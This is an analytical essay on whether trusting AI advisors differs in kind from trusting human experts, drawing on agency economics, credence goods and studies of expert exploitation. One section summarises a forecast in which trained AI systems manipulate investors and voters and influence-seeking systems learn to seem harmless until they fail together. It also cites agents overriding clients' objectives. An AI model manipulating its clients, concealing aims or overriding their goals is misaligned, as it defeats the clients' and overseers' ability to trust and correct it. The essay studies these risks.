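# Trusting AI advisors and trusting human experts: is the problem different in kind?

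## What delegating judgement involves, and what would count as a difference in kind

People often have to act on answers they could not work out for themselves. A patient takes a drug on a doctor's advice, and a couple buys a house on a surveyor's. In each case someone delegates a judgement, usually for a fee, and bears the consequences. Common problems are that the expert may be careless or may profit from bad advice, and the person who asked is poorly placed to notice either.

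AI systems now do some of this work, producing legal memos, literature reviews and engineering assessments for people who can judge the result no better than they could judge a professional's. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what this changes. The problem may be the same one with a new kind of expert, or AI systems may lack something that the existing remedies depend on.

### Client and advisor

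The *client* is the person or body that asks for intellectual work and bears the result. The *advisor* is the human expert or AI system that does the work. Economists call them the "principal" and the "agent", but programmers also use "agent" for software that acts with little supervision. In 1973, the economist Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party acts for or represents another in some domain of decisions. He called it one of the oldest and most common forms of social interaction.

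Suppose a small town lies below a 1950s earth dam, and water has begun to seep through the downstream face. Rebuilding the dam would use up the town's capital budget for a decade. Repairing it would cost a tenth as much and might be enough. Nobody on the council can follow a seepage analysis, the calculation of how water moves through the embankment and whether it will carry soil away. So the council, as client, commissions a report from an advisor, and the advisor recommends rebuilding. Whether the advisor is a consulting engineer or an AI system, the council must decide based on a report it cannot judge.

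### What the client cannot see

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted problems of this sort into two types. *Hidden action* is what the advisor does or fails to do that the client cannot observe: the engineer spends an afternoon at the dam when the job needed a week, and the report looks the same. *Hidden information* is what the advisor knows that the client does not: the engineer has noticed that a blocked drain could explain the seepage, and leaves it out. With hidden information the client may watch every step the advisor takes and still be unable to say whether it was the right step. (Economists often call hidden action "moral hazard". Arrow thought the phrase, an import from insurance, fitted only special cases.)

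It might seem that the client could wait and judge by results. Arrow's account of hidden action explains why this often fails. The advisor's action affects the outcome without fully determining it, so the outcome is a random variable whose distribution depends on the action. Put some made-up numbers on the dam. Suppose that careful advice leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse over the next ten years, and careless advice a 1 in 100 chance. Ten quiet years then have a probability of 0.999 after careful advice and 0.99 after careless advice. A council that began with even odds on whether its advisor had been careful should end at

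0.999 / (0.999 + 0.99) ≈ 50.2%.

The client has learned almost nothing from a decade of experience, even though the careless advice was ten times as dangerous. Clients are much better off when results come quickly and often, as with a weather forecaster, who has a track record within a season.

Payment by results has the same difficulty. In the standard model, the client sets a rule in advance that ties the fee to what it can observe of the outcome. For a dam, that would mean withholding the fee for decades. Arrow conceded that practice often departs from the model. He wrote that the relationship between doctor and patient fits it almost perfectly, since the patient cannot monitor the doctor's effort, yet the doctor's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers.

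The dam report is also a *credence good*, a service whose quality or necessity the client cannot judge even after receiving it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category, and the usual example is car repair. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment. Similarly, if the town rebuilds the dam and it stands for fifty years, nobody will ever learn whether the old one would have stood too.

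Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguished the harms that credence goods make possible. The client may get too little (a patch on a dam that needed rebuilding), or too much (a new dam where a patch would have done), or may pay for work that never happened (boreholes that nobody drilled). Which of these to fear depends on what the client can verify. Suppose the council asks to see the drill cores, as a car owner might ask for the old part. That rules out imaginary boreholes. It does not rule out an unnecessary dam, and on Dulleck and Kerschbamer's reasoning it may even make one more likely, since a firm that can no longer pad the bill has to do the bigger job in order to charge for it. (This assumes that the firm that diagnoses also builds.)

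They also cited evidence that the knowledge gap affects treatment. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Differences in health or in attitudes to surgery could explain some of this, so the figure is not a clean measure of needless operations, but it is consistent with informed patients being harder to sell unnecessary treatment to.

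Asking the advisor to explain is of limited help. In *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, Seger describes a physician who explains how she chose the doses and timings of a cancer treatment. If her explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence, the patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise that it is. Seger describes people who consult AI systems in the same terms, and calls both relationships "epistemically imbalanced".

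### Three ways advice can fail

Suppose the recommendation to rebuild is wrong. There are three quite different stories about how that happened, and they call for different remedies.

The advisor may be incompetent. Perhaps it applied a method meant for concrete dams to an earth dam, in good faith and with full effort. Dulleck and Kerschbamer left this possibility out of their analysis. They considered it no less important than fraud, but less specific to credence goods.

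Or the advisor may misunderstand the client and competently answer a different question from the one the client had in mind. Kolt (2026), in the legal study *Governing AI Agents*, traces this worry about AI to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who set a fast machine going should be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Kolt also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the usual form of the error: the client leaves something it cares about out of the objective, and the system finds a solution that pushes the missing thing to an extreme. If the council asks for the cheapest way to make the dam safe but doesn't mention the farmers who irrigate from the reservoir, a sound answer to that question is to keep the reservoir almost empty.

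Finally, the advisor may work against the client, in the sense that something other than the client's interest shapes the advice. The engineer's firm hopes to win the rebuilding contract. Training may have left an AI system inclined to give whatever answer sounds most responsible, or whatever its users like to hear. This can happen without anyone wishing the town harm. The usual term in the AI case is *misalignment*, a gap between what a system is disposed to pursue and what its client or developer wants.

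Hiring a better-qualified advisor would fix incompetence, and a longer conversation at the start would prevent most misunderstandings. Neither helps much when an advisor works against its client, and extra skill may make things worse, because a skilled advisor can make a slanted report more convincing. But all of these failures look alike to the council, which in each case sees a fluent document with a wrong answer in it.

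The line between misunderstanding a client and working against them is also blurrier for AI systems than for people. Kolt cites the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who argued that any gap between the reward a designer specifies and the designer's real objective creates a principal-agent problem between designer and system. So a mistake about goals in training can become a lasting tendency that later clients experience as something close to a conflict of interest.

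### What an AI advisor is

A current AI advisor is built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produces text in response to a request. According to Kolt, developers equip such a model to carry out tasks by adding the ability to break a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information in external memory, and use outside tools such as search engines, databases and other software. For the dam, the system could look up old inspection records, search for published failures of similar embankments, write and run the seepage calculation, and draft the report. With the right permissions it could also ask contractors for quotes, but somebody would still have to drill the cores and send in the measurements.

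The council pays a company for access to the system. The company decided how to train it and can change or withdraw it. So the relationship includes a third party with its own interests, although the same is true when the adviser is an engineer who works for a large firm.

Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45% of American workers, and 74% of those with a graduate degree, used AI for their jobs at least once a month in the summer of 2026. These percentages are approximate because the 20,275 workers surveyed were recruited online rather than drawn at random.

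People can also use AI without deferring to it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that, in a Gallup survey, frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), which uses the company's own data about its Claude models, records a slight rise in collaborative use, where the model complements the user's abilities. A council that takes the whole report on faith delegates much more judgement than most office workers do.

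### Difference in kind

An AI system differs from an engineer in many ways, most of which do not matter here. A *difference in kind* is one that more pay, monitoring or care would not remove, because something a safeguard depends on is absent rather than just weaker.

The distinction also applies to human advisors. An engineer who signs a report on the dam puts her licence and reputation at stake, and a council that worries about her diligence can raise the stakes with a stiffer liability clause. If the council instead receives an unsigned letter warning that the dam is about to fail, a stiffer penalty has no effect, because the anonymous writer has no licence or reputation at stake. That is a difference in kind. If an engineer hands in four thousand pages where a colleague would have needed four hundred, the council may be unable to get through them in practice, but more readers would solve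 the problem, so the difference is one of degree, however large.

This test applies to one safeguard at a time, so an AI system could differ in kind from an engineer with respect to punishment but only in degree with respect to inspection. People may also be able to supply a safeguard that is absent today. If the company behind the system agreed to answer in court for its reports, the council would again have someone to sue. A difference in kind also does not imply greater danger, since the anonymous letter might be right about the dam.

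Whether an AI advisor differs in kind from a human one then divides into three questions:

1. Is the structure of the problem new?
2. Do the old safeguards still work?
3. Does the concept of trust apply at all?

"Structure" means who knows what, who acts, and who bears the result. On that description, not much looks new. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, point out that economists who study agency and researchers who study AI alignment face the same problem of how to get agents to try to do what we want. Ross's formal version gave both parties utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome, and assumed that each party acts to maximize expected value. This is a tolerable simplification for an engineer, but it is a substantive claim that an AI system has stable preferences of this sort, and the economic models carry over only as far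 as that claim holds.

Even if trusting an AI advisor has the same structure as trusting a human expert, the remedies might fail for AI. Arrow noted that much of what keeps professionals responsible lies outside economic models, which deal in money. His examples were a code of ethics absorbed during education, formal punishments, and above all reputation. These work only on somebody who has taken the ethics to heart or who minds losing future work. The question about safeguards is whether an AI system, or the company behind it, offers anything equivalent.

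Whether an AI system can be trusted, or only relied on, is more a question about the concept of trust than about results. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whereas trust in the fuller sense is placed in someone who could betray it and answer for doing so. The town already relies on its dam, which cannot betray anyone. If an AI system is like the dam in this respect, the council might still have excellent grounds for acting on the system's report, and the safeguards around it might work well.

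There are three main positions on these questions. Some economists see an ordinary agency problem. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, grants that AI advisors may collect agency rents (what an advisor gains above the least it would accept, because the client cannot see all it knows and does), but says that anyone who thinks the case is radically different from those economists have already studied must argue for it. Kolt holds that the problems are old, but that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting an AI is even possible. According to *Caveat usor* (2023), many think that trust is a relationship between persons and that talk of trusting a machine is a kind of category mistake.

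## How clients have dealt with human experts they could not check

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks Critias how anyone could tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", roughly the ability to recognise knowledge as such. Someone with only that ability might notice that the man knew something. To find out whether he knew medicine, they would have to judge whether what he said about health and disease was true and whether he treated them correctly, which only a doctor could do. Socrates concludes that people can recognise competent practitioners only in their own craft.

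If he is right, the town council cannot tell a sound dam engineer from an impostor without studying engineering. Yet people have long used doctors and engineers, choosing them by indirect signs that they know their subject. They have also built institutions, such as licensing and malpractice law, that are supposed to make bad advice rarer. More recently, economists have measured how often experts exploit their clients anyway.

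### Choosing between two engineers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a harder version of Plato's question, in which two experts disagree and a novice must decide which to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily "blind". Goldman thought this too strong, because a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion but may have other reasons to think them good. Goldman listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

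Suppose an engineer, Hale, has told a council to rebuild its dam. The council is alarmed at the cost and hires another engineer, Moreno, who says a cheap repair will do.

The council could ask them to debate in public. Much of what they say will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements that belong to the field and that a novice cannot assess. The council can't judge whether the water pressure inside the embankment is dangerous, but if Hale claims that nobody has cleared the drains since 2019, it can check its own maintenance records. The course of the debate is also evidence. If Moreno answers every point Hale makes and Hale can't answer hers, she probably knows more, even though the council cannot judge any single answer. Goldman was cautious about this kind of inference. Quick, fluent replies are some evidence of mastery, but well-coached witnesses give them too.

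Counting how many other engineers agree is riskier than it looks. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet hearing from a hundred of them should move nobody further than hearing from the guru alone. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write H for the hypothesis that the dam needs rebuilding, A for Hale's recommendation to rebuild it, and C for a colleague's endorsement of that recommendation. The two opinions together multiply the odds on H by

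P(A and C | H) / P(A and C | not H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(C | A, H) / P(C | A, not H)].

The first bracket is the weight of Hale's opinion, and the second is the weight the colleague's opinion adds. In a made-up example that leaves Moreno aside, Hale recommends rebuilding 80% of the dams that need it and 20% of the dams that don't. His opinion multiplies the odds by 4, so a council that started at even odds should be 80% confident. An equally good colleague who took her own measurements multiplies the odds by 4 again, which brings the council to 94%. A colleague who endorses whatever Hale says multiplies them by 1, so the council stays at 80%. A former student of Hale's might endorse 95% of his sound recommendations and 70% of his unsound ones, in which case her agreement raises the council's confidence only to 84%.

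The colleague's opinion counts as evidence only if she is more likely to agree with Hale when he is right than when he is wrong. If she endorses 40% of his recommendations regardless of their merits, her agreement adds no evidence, even though she isn't following him blindly. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third person. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by how many experts are on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

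Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treated a licence or degree as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. If Hale and Moreno both hold licences, the council can infer that each once satisfied the profession's examiners, but not which of them to believe or whether the profession is right.

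Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. The council can ask whether Hale's firm also builds dams, or whether a contractor who specialises in repairs paid for Moreno's last three studies. Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the difference need not mean that anybody lied. A reader who knew nothing else about a study would still benefit from asking who funded it. Interests are less informative when a whole field shares them, for example when all its members exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding.

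Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. Plato's objection seems to apply to them too, since a novice would have to know that the expert's past answers were right. Goldman replied that a statement only experts can judge at one time can be one that anyone can judge later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what will fix it but can tell when it works again. And since a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Track records also support the other kinds of evidence. Once some engineers have proved themselves, the council has grounds for trusting the people they trained and the people they vouch for.

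This is not much help with the dam itself, since a decade without a collapse hardly distinguishes careful advice from careless advice. But the council could ask Hale and Moreno for predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how much water will seep through the dam next month if the reservoir rises by a metre. An engineer who keeps getting that right has shown some understanding of the dam, though perhaps not enough to settle whether it needs rebuilding.

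Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A later article, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. It grants that novices have little hope of settling the disputed issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement.

### When the result does not settle the matter

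Goldman's answer to Plato works best for services whose success is plain afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn, with three kinds of purchase that are easier to judge. Buyers already know what they are getting with an ordinary good such as petrol, they have to inspect a search good such as clothes before buying it, and they learn the quality of an experience good such as wine by drinking it.

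A good result does not show that the work was necessary, and *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* adds that bad results can occur even when the expert neglected nothing. For example, a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt, so a client who judged by results might fire an honest dentist.

### The safeguards, and what they assume about the expert

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, asked what institutions do for patients who cannot check their doctors' work. He first imagined a perfect insurance market, in which patients could insure themselves against failing to benefit from treatment. They would in effect pay by results, so their ignorance of medicine would no longer matter to them. Since no such market exists, patients want some other guarantee that the doctor is using her knowledge on their behalf. Arrow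 argued that other institutions develop to provide that guarantee, and that they explain much of what makes medicine different from an ordinary business.

The most general of these is a social obligation to put the patient first, which Arrow described as part of what the doctor sells. Patients can't inspect that part, so doctors have to signal it. In the America that Arrow described, doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and only about 3% of hospital beds were in profit-making hospitals. The need to signal loyalty can also work against the patient, because the safest way for a doctor to appear loyal is to give the treatment that the profession currently regards as best, even where a cheaper one would suit the patient. The trust doesn't depend on how much the doctor actually knows. Arrow remarked in a footnote that at some point in the past doctors may not have known much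 more than their patients, but he thought the market was affected by both sides' belief that they did.

Licensing is the most visible formal safeguard. A state may bar unlicensed people from practising, certify those who pass a test but let the public hire whomever it likes, or leave clients to choose unaided. Arrow thought the choice should depend on how hard it is for clients to judge for themselves and how serious a mistake would be for them. Licensing rests on the assumptions that the person who passed the examination will do the work, and that what she could do then is a guide to what she can do now. The second assumption is doubtful even for people. The economist Reuben Kessel pointed out to Arrow that licensing guarantees only training, not that a doctor will continue to perform well as medicine changes. Licensing also keeps out cheaper staff who could do simple jobs, such as vaccination,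 equally well.

**Reputation** gives experts who want to be hired again a reason to do good work, provided that future clients can find out how earlier jobs went. Its effect also depends on who does the hiring. Goldman mentioned expert witnesses whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Such a witness keeps her reputation with those lawyers by testifying strongly for the defence, so a jury should believe her less the more she cares about it. An engineer who works mostly for construction companies faces much the same incentive when she advises a town.

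Paying for a **second opinion** offers some protection, as the economist Francis Bator observed to Arrow. This assumes that the second expert does not share the first one's mistakes or gain from the same answer, which is Goldman's point about independence. A second opinion also takes time, so it is more useful to a council that can wait a month for Moreno's report than to a woman in labour who has to decide at once.

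The council could also **separate diagnosis from treatment** by hiring Hale to assess the dam on condition that his firm may not bid for the rebuilding. Many countries similarly stop doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. If the temptation to give bad advice comes from the profit on the work that follows, separation removes it without anyone having to judge the advice. It does not protect the council from an engineer who is incompetent, or who hopes that the construction company will hire him next year. It may also cost more, because the builder will have to inspect the dam again.

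In an **audit**, another expert examines a sample of the work. This works only if the work leaves evidence that a competent outsider can understand, and if the person under audit either doesn't know which jobs the auditor will pick or can't make them look better than they are. Arrow thought that hospital treatment and surgery were probably less open to abuse than general practice, because colleagues casually see more of them. Such casual observation is a weak but inexpensive form of audit. Auditing everything would be very expensive, and at some point clients would spend more on catching another cheat than they would lose to that cheat. This is one reason to take seriously the phrase "optimal amount of fraud" in the title of Darby and Karni's paper.

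Lawyers, trustees and some financial professionals owe their clients a **fiduciary duty**, a legal duty of loyalty. It helps clients who cannot judge the advice they receive, because a court can often enforce it without deciding whether the advice was good. If Hale secretly owned shares in the construction company, the council could complain about the shares without challenging the seepage analysis. This protection depends on the expert's conflicts of interest taking a form that outsiders can recognise, usually money or a relationship, and on the expert being aware of them and able to set them aside. A sincere professional prejudice in favour of concrete would not count as disloyalty.

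**Malpractice liability** requires someone to judge the expert's work. The usual standard is the skill and care of an ordinary competent practitioner, and a bad outcome does not by itself show that the expert fell short of it. So the injured client normally needs another member of the profession to testify, which colleagues may be reluctant to do. Liability works only if the harm is discovered while there is still someone to sue, a court can trace it to the advice, and the expert has something to lose.

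The evidence on whether liability changes experts' behaviour is mixed. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) reviewed studies of childbirth, of which two found that more malpractice risk led to slightly more caesareans, another found no effect, and another found a sizeable fall. But in a laboratory market game with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that making sellers liable for insufficient treatment greatly improved the outcome, while letting them build a reputation had little influence. The experimenters knew what each buyer needed, however, whereas a court has to work that out from the testimony of experts.

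### What experts do when clients cannot judge

Exploitation is hard for clients to notice and for researchers to measure, because both require knowing what the right advice would have been. Some researchers get around this by comparing what experts recommend to clients with what the experts choose for themselves.

An estate agent who keeps 1.5% of the price of a house has a reason to tell her client to accept the first decent offer, because holding out for another $10,000 would earn her only $150 and take several more weeks of viewings. If she were selling her own house, she would keep nearly all of the $10,000. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared sales of agents' own houses with sales of their clients' houses. After adjustment for the houses' recorded features, the agents' houses sold for 3.7% more, or about $11,000 on a $300,000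 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

Agents may own nicer houses in ways the records miss, or they may be more patient than their clients. Neither explanation obviously accounts for another finding by Levitt and Syverson, that the distortion was larger where the information gap between agent and client was larger.

Childbirth allows a closer comparison, because the patient is sometimes a doctor herself. Johnson and Rehavi used records from California and Texas, which account for almost a quarter of American births. When insurers pay by the procedure, obstetricians typically receive a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery, and a caesarean takes less time on average. Mothers who were physicians were 7–9% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. Since about a third of births in both states are by caesarean, that amounts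 to two or three fewer operations per hundred births. Differences in the mothers' choice of hospital and doctor explained only about a fifth of the gap.

Mothers who were physicians were no more likely than other mothers to attempt labour. Their lower C-section rate came from the operations that obstetricians recommended once labour had begun, when an ordinary patient can rarely get independent advice. An earlier version of the study found an 11% gap for these operations, according to The Incidental Economist's *Physician-mothers have lower C-section rates*.

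Johnson and Rehavi then looked at a group of California hospitals owned by a health insurer. Nearly all the doctors there earn a salary, and a caesarean costs the owner money. Mothers without medical training had fewer caesareans in these hospitals than in hospitals with a financial incentive to operate. Physician mothers had the same rate in both, after adjustment for risk. So the incentive seems to have affected only the patients who could not evaluate the advice. The physicians and their babies also had fewer complications, which suggests they were not turning down operations they needed.

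Salaried hospitals do not necessarily give neutral advice, because on Johnson and Rehavi's theory obstetricians will recommend too few caesareans wherever the operation loses money. Money also isn't the only influence on the decision. In *A Doctor Will See You Now* (2016), Johnson, Rehavi and colleagues found that obstetricians were about 25% more likely to perform a caesarean on their own patients than on patients they had not met. Perhaps it is harder to watch a long labour when you know the person. A high caesarean rate by itself is therefore a poor measure of exploitation, and the comparison between the two types of hospital is stronger evidence.

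Other researchers have posed as clients with a problem whose solution they already knew. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, took computers with a planted fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that an insurer would reimburse the cost, mostly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for hours they hadn't worked. The customer knew equally little about computers in both cases but seemed less likely to care about the bill when an insurer was paying, and repair shops gave much the same explanation for the increase in a follow-up survey.

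Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. More than a quarter of them recommended treatment. Some may have been honestly mistaken or over-cautious, but dentists with spare capacity recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often, and spare capacity shouldn't affect how a dentist reads an X-ray. Seeming well informed did not significantly help the patient. It is evidently a weaker protection than being a doctor was in the delivery room, perhaps because the dentists could tell that the patient was not an expert.

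The clearest test of how a client's knowledge affects an expert's honesty comes from taxis. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) had assistants take 348 rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Passengers who seemed not to know the local fares were about fifteen percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. How rich the passenger looked made no difference. A detour is a very simple kind of bad advice, but this simplicity let the researchers separate the effect of not knowing the route from the effect of not knowing the price.

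*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used public disciplinary records to follow American financial advisers after they were caught, which none of these experiments did. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, which suggests that many employers care about reputation. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were also about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Misconduct was more common at firms that served retail customers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents. Reputation appears to have worked poorly for the people who most needed it, because a public record protects only clients who know that it exists and read it.

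These studies suggest that human experts often exploit their clients, but usually only to a limited extent. Most of the dentists recommended no treatment, and estate agents cost their clients a few per cent of the price of a house. This may be partly because clients are rarely completely ignorant. A homeowner may not be able to tell whether to wait another week, but she knows roughly what the house next door sold for, and an agent who advised her to accept half of that would lose the sale. Partial knowledge like hers limits how much an expert can exploit a client, so a tourist in Athens can be exploited more than a local who knows the city.

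### Exploitation that nobody could have detected

All of this evidence comes from cases in which someone could eventually check the expert. House prices are on record, and the computer researchers had planted the fault themselves. The disciplinary records contain only misconduct that somebody noticed and reported, so the true share of advisers who have cheated a client must be at least 7% and could be much higher. If Hale recommends an unnecessary dam and the town builds it, the case will never appear in a researcher's database.

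Comparing experts with their own clients also fails to detect bad advice that the experts themselves believe. Doctors who believed in bloodletting had themselves bled. An eighteenth-century researcher using Johnson and Rehavi's method might have found that physicians and their patients received much the same treatment, and concluded that the patients were well cared for.

Experts have the most reason for restraint where someone might catch them, and those are also the cases that researchers can study, so the reassuring findings may not extend to other cases. The few per cent that estate agents take, for example, is a poor guide to what a dishonest engineer would do with a dam. Some engineers would behave just as well if nobody could check, out of conscience or professional pride, but the field studies don't show how many.

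## The economic case that an AI advisor is an ordinary agent

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI advisors to take advantage of their clients only within limits, as most human experts do. He argued this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post replying to a much more pessimistic forecast by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described people losing control gradually, without a malicious machine taking everyone by surprise. In the first half of his story, developers improve AI systems by trial and error, which works best when they can score the results soon afterwards. They can easily score whether an advisor has persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to score whether it has helped Bob work out if he should. Reported crime is also easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper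 is easier to measure than real control over resources. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Investors, for example, would end up with advisors who manipulate them into thinking their money is having an impact.

People would notice and correct some of these failures for a while, until the corrections became too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano thought people would keep getting richer for some time, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong.

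The second half is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well too, because doing good work would help it get more responsibility. If developers then favoured systems that seemed harmless, they would be rewarding skill at seeming harmless. Such systems might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack, when many could fail together and leave people unable to recover. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce them. In the discussion under the essay, he added that in his median forecast people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

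### Hanson's answer

Hanson read this as a prediction that, as AI systems became more capable, agency rents and other losses from delegation would grow so fast that clients ended up worse off than before. He knew of nothing in economics to support that. He thought it more plausible that the losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so that a client who delegates twice as much gets about twice the value and loses about twice as much.

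Hanson's main argument is that intelligence does not in itself make an agent harder to manage. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which means that they reason correctly in every possible situation. No AI system could be cleverer than that, yet the models typically produce modest rents. Economists have also identified many conditions that make agency harder, and Hanson's list of them does not include intelligence. Clients have more trouble when agents know and do more that nobody else can see, when luck has more influence on the results, when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, and when clients can threaten more extreme outcomes. Impatience and risk aversion also make matters worse.

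Hanson also asked his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who must choose ministers from candidates who all understand the kingdom better than the child does. He suspected that the child would do better with abler ministers. Less able ministers can also steal, and they are more likely to lose a war.

Hanson placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is an exception. He also said that even if it were one, people should not try to solve the problem so long before they knew the details. That advice has dated faster than the rest, because many of the details are now available. In a 2023 comment under the post, Phelps and Ranson reported that they had given a simple online shopping task to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the agents overrode their clients' objectives.

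Hanson qualified his claim about smarter agents with "all else equal", but a smarter advisor may well know more that its client cannot see, and hidden information is the first item on his own list. Christiano replied along these lines. He said that most economists would treat greater intelligence as a form of greater information, and that the standard models leave out the intelligence gap that worries him because they make the client infinitely intelligent too. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as what agents know about their own ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that kind.

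### What hidden effort costs

A simple model of agency rent helps with this disagreement. Suppose the council wants an advisor to find out where water is entering its dam. A careful search costs the advisor 10 (in thousands of dollars, say) and finds the leak with probability 0.9. A careless search costs nothing and finds it with probability 0.6. The council can see whether the advisor found the leak, but not how hard it looked. It cannot fine the advisor for failing, so it offers a bonus *b* for success. The advisor will be careful only if that pays at least as well as being careless:

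0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.6b, so b ≥ 33.3.

With the smallest bonus that works, the council expects to pay 0.9 × 33.3 = 30 for a search that costs the advisor 10. The remaining 20 is the agency rent.

Carlier and Davidson wrote that AI agents would get some rents, then changed "would" to "could" after a reader suggested that competition would eliminate them. In this model, underbidding does not eliminate the rent. A rival who accepted a bonus of 20 would expect to make 8 by being careful and 12 by being careless, so the council would get a careless search. Competition removes the rent only if advisors can pay for the job in advance, for instance by giving the council 20 for the chance to earn the bonus. An AI system has no savings, but the company that sells it does. The bonus might also have to go to the company, since incentive pay "has no purchase" on the system itself, according to *Data Governance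 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

If the advisor is more skilled, so that even its careless searches succeed with probability 0.8, the condition becomes 0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.8b. The bonus must rise to 100, and the rent to 80. Effort costs the same as before, but finding the leak is now much weaker evidence of a careful search. So Hanson is right that intelligence does not appear in the model, but it can still matter, as Christiano rightly says, because skill may make effort harder to infer from results.

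Whether the more skilled advisor leaves the council worse off depends on how much finding the leak is worth. If it is worth 200, the council does better with the skilled advisor, because it can skip the bonus and expect 160 from a careless search. The less skilled advisor would leave it with 150 after the bonus. If finding the leak is worth 1,000, the council can expect 870 from the less skilled advisor and only 810 from the skilled one. So even in a textbook model, a more able agent can leave a client worse off. The loss is limited, because the council could always skip the skilled advisor's bonus and expect 800.

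Other economists and computer scientists have applied this kind of reasoning to AI directly. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that AI systems already have the two features that matter, which are private information and goals that may diverge from the client's. The private information includes whatever text the system has in front of it, the parameters that determine its behaviour, and any reasoning it does not reveal. They illustrate the remedy with a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works and who therefore gets a bonus for finding gold. (They set the bonus at 100, although on their own numbers 30 would be enough.)

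*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds a hidden-effort problem in the way companies charge for AI. An advisor that bills for computation gains by using more than the job needs, much like a repair shop that charges for extra hours. The paper proposes a contract that ties the advisor's pay to the quality of its output and lets the advisor choose which language model to use and how much computation to spend. In tests with six pairs of models, simple learning programs in the roles of client and advisor settled on contracts close to the ones the theory predicts. This supports Hanson's view, at least where the client can measure the quality of the answer.

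### An advisor who wants a little more than the client does

An advisor may also work hard, discover the right answer, and then misreport it. Suppose the right amount to spend on the dam is a number between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (the cost of a complete rebuild), with every value equally likely. The advisor learns the number, but the council does not. The council's loss is the square of the difference between what it spends and what it should have spent. The advisor always wants the council to spend 0.1 more than the right amount.

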